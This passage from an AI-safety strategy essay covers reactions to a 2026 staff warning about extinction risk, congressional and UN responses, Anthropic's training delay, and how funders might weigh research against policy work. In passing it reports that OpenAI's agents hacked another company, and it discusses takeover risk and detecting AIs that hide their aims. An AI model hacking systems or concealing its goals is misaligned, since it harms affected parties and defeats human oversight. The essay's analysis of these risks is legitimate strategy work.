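Ball thinks the extinction story came from the AI industry itself. He says companies present their engineers as geniuses who build things the rest of us can't understand, so reporters treat the engineers' fears as expert findings. The warnings can also work as advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Both companies had reason to want attention because they were preparing to go public. Nolan reports that Anthropic hoped for a valuation approaching $2 trillion.

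Marketing is a weak explanation for Coxon's post. He gave up his own shares, and few companies would choose to tell future investors that they have no plan for controlling their main product. Ball makes a stronger point when he complains that interviewers seldom asked how anyone had arrived at a figure of 10%. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at forecasting human extinction, and the inconsistent survey answers from 2022 suggest that experts' estimates are unreliable.

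The computer scientist Cal Newport called the staff's statements "deranged" but still wanted Congress to consider acting. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that systems built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents with hacking tools, few limits, and permission to run unsupervised for days. He says ordinary coding agents are much safer. OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of records of those coding agents' work and found no high-severity incidents.

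Newport proposes that companies stop building the dangerous kind of AI, which he expects would cost them almost no revenue. A legislator could write a rule more easily from this proposal than from a general warning about superintelligence. The cost may be higher than he thinks, because companies also want agents that can do research for days without help. A ban would have to separate those agents from the ones with hacking tools, which is difficult when the same system can do long research and use hacking tools.

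Forlini complained that Coxon had offered neither evidence nor a plan. He published no documents, described no decision in which managers had ignored a warning, and suggested no law. She therefore thought his post was more likely to cause anxiety than change. The post did not meet one of the eight conditions for a useful warning shot, because it did not come with a response that was ready to use.

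Other people soon made proposals. Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act without waiting for another warning shot. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for licences, legal liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. By then the difficulty was the range of proposals, from a single safety feature to a complete ban.

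### The response from Congress and the United Nations

Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Dozens of members of Congress asked for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI.

The lawmakers' plans had little in common. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" for a person to turn an AI off. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Moran, by contrast, wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

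Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. The Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea because the committee could "do that work for me" and other members' staff would not have to learn about AI in depth. The committee could shorten the response lag if it became expert enough to write good laws, but it could also let everyone else put the subject aside, as bystanders often do.

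The leaders who set Congress's agenda showed little urgency. The House was due to meet on only four more days before the November elections. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use part of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign that he wanted broader rules for AI. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. The new Congress would first sit almost four months after Coxon's post, and at the rate METR measured, the time horizon of the best public models would double by then.

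The alarm also reached the United Nations, whose General Assembly opened two weeks after the post. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes that week. On Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face (the AI company that OpenAI's agents had hacked) asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

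President Trump told the same audience that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so his refusal became common knowledge too. A government that would restrain its own companies only if the United States did the same now had good reason to wait, and could expect other governments to conclude the same.

A week later Trump and six company heads signed the voluntary safety accord. It was not legally binding, though 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

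### Whether the attention lasted

AI stayed in the news through October. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety on 5 October, and a small group demonstrated outside City Hall beforehand. But AI never came close to dominating the midterm elections on 3 November. Hartig (2026) reported in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that the economy was voters' top issue. Saad (2026) put healthcare and the war in Iran near the top as well in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. On the eve of the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

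Neither party had much to gain from talking about AI, and parties will probably talk about other issues if AI doesn't win them votes. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in another September poll.

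Aguirre's organisation responded to the Senate results with a statement titled *The pro-human movement is winning*. Some candidates may well have benefited from opposing the AI industry, but voters had other priorities. Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reported these priorities among voters from both major parties. This makes it hard to read the results as voters' judgement on the risk of extinction from AI, and it gives the new Congress little reason to act quickly on AI.

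Anger about data centres has had more tangible effects. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new building. Opponents of a data centre know where it will be and which official can refuse permission, whereas people who fear superintelligence have no such official to turn to. However, a company that cannot build in one state can try another.

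On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, so there is no good reason to credit Coxon with it. Anthropic would continue smaller-scale research during the delay. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

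The announcement was important partly because it was public, so rivals could see that one company had slowed down. But the delay was short, and nothing obliged anyone else to join in. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the 42 days for which Anthropic would wait. If the same ratio held for longer delays, one company acting alone would have to stop training new models for 14 to 21 months to give the world one extra month.

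## What to fund if recognition comes early or late

Anthropic's pause gained only a few days, partly because no other company had joined it. The value of a funded project also depends on what other people do later. Here, recognition comes early if governments and large companies take AI's dangers seriously while they still have time to act, and late if they do so only around the point of no return or after it. The alarm of September 2026 produced many statements but little binding action, so it did not settle whether recognition will come early or late.

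### Work that companies will do anyway

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris argued that people should choose their research based on how fast they expect takeoff to be. If it is fast, the people who are already worried will do most of the safety work, so they should try to solve the central technical problems. If it is slow, companies will meet many of the same problems in their own products, so those already worried should look for the ones that companies will neglect.

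Shlegeris's example was a group of methods for checking an AI's work. In one, people use an existing AI to help them judge a newer one. In another, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. He once thought only safety researchers would pursue these methods, but he came to think any company would try the simple versions, because it would be strange not to use the best available tool. The useful early work is to find out where such methods fail. Choosing a project therefore requires guessing what will be obvious to companies, and when.

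One reader doubted that companies' work would help much. Engineers building a self-driving car might fix 1,001 separate faults, for instance by making the car slightly more likely to look at street signs. The car would behave well, but the fixes would be useless for any other kind of AI. A whole industry could work like this until AGI arrived. If so, Shlegeris's advice still holds, but companies will leave more work undone than he expected.

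Steven Byrnes replied that people should work on the central problems now even if they are certain that takeoff will be slow. If takeoff lasts eight years and the research takes nine, starting when takeoff begins is too late. Hiring more people helps only up to a point, because some steps have to follow others. Developers also need to know which kind of AI is safer long before they build it, or they can't favour that kind. If somebody proved that no system built with today's methods could be made safe, and that the only solution was a worldwide ban, governments would much rather have the proof now than in five years.

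Persuasion takes time too. Every organisation with a supercomputer would have to understand and apply the safety measures, and scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Byrnes's argument about research is weaker now, because AI can answer in hours some mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. AI has done less to speed up convincing a cabinet or a company's board.

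### How other people's spending changes the value of a grant

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a general theory of when to do such work. His main reason for waiting was that people understand distant problems poorly. Somebody who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that a different danger mattered more, or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done too early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

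Some work is worth more when done early. A change of direction saves more effort the sooner people make it, and new skills or political influence last for the rest of a career. An hour spent recruiting could eventually produce a hundred hours of other people's work. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of mostly recruiting, training and setting priorities, then more specific research in the decades after.

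He later added a reason to do some specific research early, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on its dangers, so each extra person makes more difference. Cotton-Barratt turned this into a simple model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). When nobody knows whether a problem will take a million dollars or ten billion to solve, each doubling of total spending adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total people will spend on the problem before they need the answer.

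Suppose each doubling adds five percentage points, and a funder has $10 million to give:

| What others will spend | Gain in the chance of success from another $10 million |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.69 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.072 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.0072 percentage points |

If recognition raises other people's spending on a problem from $100 million to $10 billion, the same grant for that problem does almost a hundred times less good. But if companies spend billions on making chatbots polite and very little on detecting whether an AI is hiding its aims, a grant for detection keeps most of its value.

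Cotton-Barratt used the model to compare safety work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that later AI would receive ten times as much safety work in total:

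Value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on the less likely case came out about three times as valuable because so few people would have time to do it. This ratio is very uncertain, ranging from 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each quantity to 153 with the highest.

It also assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, so that a field that is 1% bigger now stays 1% bigger. In that model, work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought reality was somewhere between the two models. A funder should therefore judge a project on later AI largely by how many people it will bring into the field.

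In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come sooner than that, so writing a book keeps about 80% of its value. Similar reasoning applies to founding a research field or rising through a government department. But he also expects more people to work on safety later, which makes direct work more valuable now.

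Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI that comes early. People who already specialise in AI's dangers may instead neglect projects that need five years or more.

### A break-even example

A funder choosing between safety research and policy preparation can combine these considerations in a short calculation. The values here are invented. Suppose a grant for research is worth 10 if recognition comes late, when few others are doing the work, and 2 if it comes early. The same grant for policy preparation is worth 1 if recognition comes late, because nobody in power will use it in time, and 8 if it comes early. If p is the chance of late recognition, the expected values are:

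Research: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Policy: 1p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p

Research and policy are each worth 5.2 when the chance of late recognition, p, is 40%. At 60%, research is worth 6.8 and policy 3.8. At 20%, research is worth 3.6 and policy 6.6.

The break-even point also depends on tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of money buys. If good researchers are so scarce that a research grant achieves half as much, research is worth 5 and 1 instead of 10 and 2. The funder should then prefer policy unless the chance of late recognition is at least 64%. If instead politicians are so hard to persuade that policy grants achieve half as much, the break-even point falls to 17%.

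Leverage, meaning how much the final outcome depends on the funder's work, has a different effect. Suppose useful work matters twice as much when recognition comes late, because nobody else is there to correct mistakes. The value of each option under late recognition then doubles, and research becomes the better choice once the chance of late recognition reaches 25%. Two funders who both put that chance at 30% can therefore reasonably disagree about where to give if they disagree about leverage.

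Neither of them has to give everything to one side. If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumed, spending from all sources should be divided in proportion to the two values. With a 60% chance of late recognition, research would get 64% of the money and policy 36%. An individual funder's best choice depends on how far current spending is from that division. If the values were equal and others were already spending $90 million on research and $10 million on policy, the next $80 million should all go to policy.

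### Why researchers and funders may need different targets

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It suggests that funders and experienced researchers should prepare for different dates, because money takes longer to produce useful work than an experienced researcher does.

Two people at Forethought each estimated how good the future would be in the 2027 and 2035 worlds if AI did not take over. They multiplied the chances of avoiding several other failures, such as a tiny group gaining control of almost everything. One estimated 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other estimated 0.044 and 0.068. By these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 world. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would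 therefore do more good in the 2027 world only if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

Forethought finds it plausible that people who already know the field can do this. It is more doubtful about funders, because new organisations need time to hire and train staff. Funders may get an unusually good opportunity later, because once AI can do a safety researcher's job, they could pay for thousands of equally skilled copies without recruiting anyone. This would work best if takeoff were slow enough for people to use such systems safely for an extended period.

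The estimates deserve little weight, and Forethought warns that its contributors might have reached a different ranking on another day. The point about hiring is more reliable. By December 2026, the earliest of the three dates was about a year away, and a new organisation might spend most of that year finding staff. A funder who takes that date seriously should therefore give to existing teams.

Many people who care about AI safety own shares in leading AI companies, so they are likely to be richest if AI advances quickly, which is also when they will have the least time to spend the money well.

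### Forethought's three paths

The order in which AI changes the world matters as well as the speed. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, first published in December 2025, describes three possible orders and suggests different priorities for each.

On the silent path, today's institutions will still be in charge when the intelligence explosion happens. Forethought prioritizes preparing to automate safety research so that it keeps up with capabilities research. Preparing a coordinated slowdown might also be worthwhile, because a slowdown would lengthen the most dangerous period. Most other problems can wait until superintelligent AI can help, provided the first such systems are safe.

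In a turbocharged economy, AI transforms many industries before AGI arrives, making some people extremely rich while others lose their jobs. AI is a much bigger political issue by then, so plans that need strong political support become more realistic. But governments may have fallen behind private companies, and different people may hold power. Forethought recommends working out how to use huge amounts of automated intellectual work for good, and planning how to keep governments from losing control of events or falling under a small group's control. It also suggests preparing laws and technical standards for AI agents about as capable as people.

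On the third path, AI first improves collective reasoning. People use it to find information, forecast events and negotiate, so leaders understand their situation better than anyone can today. Forethought would then prepare ambitious agreements between many countries or companies, and spend less on plans that depend on how institutions make decisions now. The same tools could also mislead millions of people at once, so somebody would need to test which tools deserve trust.

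Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention because it is the easiest to imagine. It accepts that safety work would be most neglected on that path, but doubts that the people now worried about AI could do much to help. They may have more influence over the earliest changes, which they can predict better and nobody can go back and improve later. Funders might also change the order in which technologies arrive, for example by paying for forecasting and negotiation tools to be in use before the most dangerous systems arrive.

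The events of 2026 don't clearly match any of these paths, so a funder who prepared for only one would probably have prepared for the wrong conditions. AI sped up research inside at least one leading company while adding little to productivity elsewhere, as on the silent path, but it also became a major political subject.

Research on whether recognition will come early or late can be a better use of money than another project that helps in only one case. In the break-even example, a funder who gives late recognition a 40% chance can expect a value of 5.2. If the funder could learn the answer before choosing, the expected value would be 8.8 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8). Perfect foresight is impossible, so research would capture only part of this gain.

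People also cannot leave every problem to superintelligent AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some problems will arrive before superintelligence does, and that some solutions will work only before it arrives. For instance, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. The time before a winner emerges would also be when to negotiate the kind of shared prize that slows the race in Tan's model. The paper also recommends removing rules that would make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, since officials without it could not keep up.

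### Comparing the options

The table compares six kinds of work that a funder could support now.

| Option | If recognition comes late | If recognition comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Very valuable, because few others are doing it | Valuable on problems that companies overlook |
| Automated safety research | Could supply most of the work in the final months | Still useful, but companies and governments will pay for much of it |
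| Policies drafted for a crisis | Little use unless officials can act within weeks | Save time and make a badly written law less likely |
| Public communication | Of little use, because it has failed to bring recognition forward | Can turn general concern into support for particular measures |
| Government expertise | A few trained officials may be all a government has | Necessary for writing and enforcing rules |
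| Evaluation and disclosure | May provide the only warning | Show officials which rules are needed and whether they work |

Evaluation and disclosure are the best things to fund whether recognition comes early or late, because they help if it comes early and can make early recognition more likely. In *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, Davidson urged AI companies to watch for signs that AI was speeding up their own research. They could track how fast their software improves, test whether AI can do difficult research tasks alone, and run trials of how much it helps their staff. He wanted outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time these signs appeared. METR now makes some of these measurements at Anthropic, but existing disclosure laws let companies withhold much of what they know about internal models from the public.

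Government expertise is also useful in both cases, but it takes years to build. An official who already understands AI can advise a minister on the first day of a crisis, while a grant made that day would only start training one. By contrast, automated safety research becomes far more productive as AI improves, but only if people can tell good work from bad. In METR's 2026 trial, AI models designed no tests that METR's staff considered useful, so funders could start by paying for better ways to check such work.

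Preparing crisis policies is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if late recognition is more likely. *Our current big stupid* complains that few people are planning for a future with more concern and political will, because much of the field considers only what politicians would accept today. If experts had already written the detailed requirements for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, officials might not need the full 180 days it allows them, although drafting a law in advance would not make Congress vote any faster.

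Funders could also support advance agreements, like the one Grace proposed, on what evidence would justify stricter measures. Amodei has said he would support much stronger rules if there were clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write them, but he and a regulator might disagree about whether an incident qualified. If Barnett is right that governments will regulate obvious dangers on their own, money is better spent preparing such agreements than persuading governments to act.

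Public communication is the riskiest of the six, because most of its value comes from making early recognition more likely. If a campaign fails to do that, it achieves little else, while a research project may be useful whatever the public thinks. Even a successful campaign may convince people that AI is powerful without convincing them that it is dangerous.

### What funders support now

The field's stated priorities have moved towards policy. Advocacy, policy and governance ranked highest in a survey of AI safety leaders at a February 2026 summit, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA. Asya Bergal of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argued that many people about to join research organisations would do more good by starting or joining groups that train and recruit others.

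Technical research has nonetheless attracted large sums. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to give about $40 million for it over five months, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research. The institute also evaluates models, so the British government is a major supporter of both evaluation and expertise within government. AI companies have the most control over automated safety research because they own the strongest models and much of the computing power.

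Advocacy has been harder to fund. The CeSIA essay complains that the Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups lobbying on AI safety in Washington, could not get funding. Its author doesn't know the grantmakers' reasons and accepts that they may have been good. Research grants are easier to defend because a clumsy campaign can turn politicians against the cause, while a useless paper only wastes money. Drafting policies for a crisis seems to be the least supported of the six options, perhaps because nobody can show results until the crisis comes.

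### Whether political will is the bottleneck

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that one more hour or dollar now does more good in advocacy than in research, because companies and governments are not applying known measures. In mid-2026, for example, the United States still did not require companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, although the government's AI plan had mentioned the idea. The paper's author runs an organisation that does such advocacy and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

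The author blames this mainly on ignorance, and estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society groups. American organisations working on AI governance employed about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for every researcher.

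One conversation is unlikely to be enough to persuade an official. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters changed their attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. It concludes that officials need to hear the same message many times from independent people. On this view, funders make a mistake when they reject a second group for repeating what the first group says.

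Ryan Greenblatt's estimates suggest roughly how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put that risk at about 45% if companies make only today's modest efforts, and at 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%, because so much depends on how well governments would carry out the agreement. With the newer figure, a campaign that made such an agreement one percentage point more likely would lower the risk by 0.26 percentage points (0.01 × 26). A research project would have to lower the risk from 45% to about 44.7% to do as much good without an agreement. Both effects are hard to measure, so the comparison mainly shows that advocacy with a small chance of success can still be worth funding.

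Some readers doubted that the known measures were good enough. One expected future systems to keep learning after release, which could make many of today's tests useless. The author replied that applying the tests would also show people when they stop working. That is a good reason to require the tests, but researchers would still have plenty to do once the tests fail.

The same reader preferred an idea associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that a crisis changes what is politically possible and politicians then adopt whatever plans are available. If so, writing plans is more urgent than building support. The author partly agreed, but thought politicians would choose the plans of people they already trusted. Both could be right, and then a funder should pay the same people to write plans and get to know officials.

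A professional policy advocate accepted most of the essay but questioned its focus on officials' beliefs. The advocate argued that American politicians need votes and money, and that the AI industry will always have more money, so campaigners have to win over voters. They need research on which messages persuade which people, because some messages make opponents more hostile. By this argument, some research spending also makes advocacy more effective.

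The policy analyst Dean Ball worries that early laws would lock in mistakes, and he has little confidence in the American government's competence. The essay responds that if the chance of a takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is the greater risk. This argument holds only if the proposed laws would lower the chance of a takeover.

The essay's evidence of ignorance was also weaker than it first appeared. Only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation used the word "takeover". When a reader had an AI search for the idea instead of the word, it found that 108 submissions, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The author replied that only about nine discussed it as a threat to humanity's existence. Many organisations may know about the problem but avoid mentioning its most alarming form. That would be closer to pluralistic ignorance than to plain ignorance.

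Advocates have had some success with very few people. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of Canadian politicians to sign a statement, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number was doubling roughly every 5.5 months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so by about autumn 2027:

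log₂(268 ÷ 40) × 5.5 ≈ 15 months

The time horizon of the best AI models would double about four times in those 15 months. People who talk about a danger may also be far from ready to vote for a particular law.

September 2026 was a partial test of the essay's claim. If only political will had been missing, the members of Congress who suddenly wanted action should have been able to unite behind an existing proposal instead of promoting so many different ones. But the House's leaders also left almost no time for any AI bill, as we would expect if too few powerful people cared. A funder could learn which problem was worse by paying someone to ask the staff of the members who wanted action whether those members had lacked votes, time or a bill they could support.
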